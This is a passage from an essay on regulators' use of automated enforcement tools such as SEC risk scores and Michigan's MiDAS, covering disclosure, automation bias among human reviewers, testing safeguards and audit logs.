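The harm from disclosing how a tool works depends on what the tool measures. If advisers learned that the SEC's model counts negative words in their filings, they could quickly remove those words without changing anything else, though a past violation would be harder to remove from their record. If they learned that paying for client referrals raised their score, some might stop paying, which could be good for their clients.

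Publishing the exact threshold for a trading alert would help every insider who wanted to stay just below it. Far fewer people would benefit if the SEC told one defendant, after filing charges, that the alert compared her trades with the previous 60 days. Regulators could reasonably publish the kinds of tools and data they use and tell the people they accuse what part a tool played, while keeping current thresholds secret from both the public and the accused. An independent reviewer with access to the thresholds could check that they worked as the agency claimed.

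An accused firm's needs also depend on how the regulator used the tool. If a score only prompted an examination, and examiners then found forged bank statements, the firm mainly has to answer for the statements. If the regulator relies on a calculation to prove its case, the firm needs the data and the method to challenge them.

### Safeguards that a regulator can test

An agency can reduce automation bias by having reviewers form a view before they see the score. An examiner would read the adviser's file, write down a provisional conclusion, then see the score and decide whether to change that conclusion. The agency would keep both the provisional and final conclusions.

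Human review helps only if the reviewer and the software make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly suspects 20 percent of honest firms. If their errors are independent, they will both suspect only 4 percent of honest firms, but if the reviewer just follows the software, they will both suspect 20 percent. Requiring both to agree also lets more violators escape. If each independently catches 80 percent of violators, they will both catch only 64 percent, and the other 36 percent will escape. Medicine offers some indirect support for combining independent opinions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different errors.

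Hiding the score isn't enough if the reviewer knows that the software flagged every file on the desk. The agency could mix in unflagged files, but if they made up half the total, each reviewer would have twice as much to read. It makes more sense to do this with only a sample of the flagged files.

A regulator can also test directly whether reviewers follow the score. It could give 40 reviewers an old file in which the records clearly show that a suspicious trade was a hedge, showing 20 of them a high score and 20 a low one. If 14 of those who see the high score recommend an investigation and only 3 of those who see the low score do, reviewers are letting the score override evidence that should have settled the question.

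Requiring written reasons takes fewer resources, but the reasons are easier to fake. A reviewer who writes "high risk score and unusual trading" has only repeated the software's flag. A useful form would require reviewers to name the violation they suspect, the innocent explanation that seems most likely, and the record they opened to test that explanation. They should have to provide the same information whether they agree or disagree with the software, or they will learn that agreeing is less work. A language model can now fill in such a form convincingly, so supervisors should sometimes check the reviewer's answers against the record.

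SEC staff have asked for the reasons behind the results of enforcement tools. Engstrom and Ho reported that in 2020 staff could choose whether to use the tools, so the agency's technologists had to win them over, partly by making the models easier to explain. Engstrom and Ho also noted that the SEC could make the tools mandatory, which would remove some of the pressure to make them explainable.

None of this shows what the software has missed. Random examinations can find firms it overlooked, and reviewers can reopen a random sample of closed alerts to look for missed problems. Engstrom and Ho propose a broader check they call prospective benchmarking, in which an agency sets aside a random group of cases for staff to decide without the software and compares the results.

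Comparing decisions made with and without the tool would require quite large groups of cases. If staff decided wrongly in 15 percent of cases without the tool and 10 percent with it, a comparison using 100 cases in each group could easily miss the difference, while 1,000 in each would very probably reveal it. Someone would also have to judge which decisions were wrong, preferably without knowing which group they came from.

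An agency can record how often reviewers overrule the software. A low rate might mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking, so the agency has to compare the rate with how often the software is right. If only 5 out of 100 flags are correct, a reviewer who agrees with 90 of them has approved at least 85 mistakes. Setting a target for overruling the software would be a bad idea, though, because staff could meet it by dismissing correct flags.

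The record should also show who made each decision and when. In the Michigan lawsuit, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's log had the word "batch" beside each step, meaning that MiDAS had taken it automatically. The steps were seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The log is strong evidence that no examiner made the findings. It doesn't prove that the accusation was false, and Mendyk later admitted the alleged fraud in a settlement with the agency.
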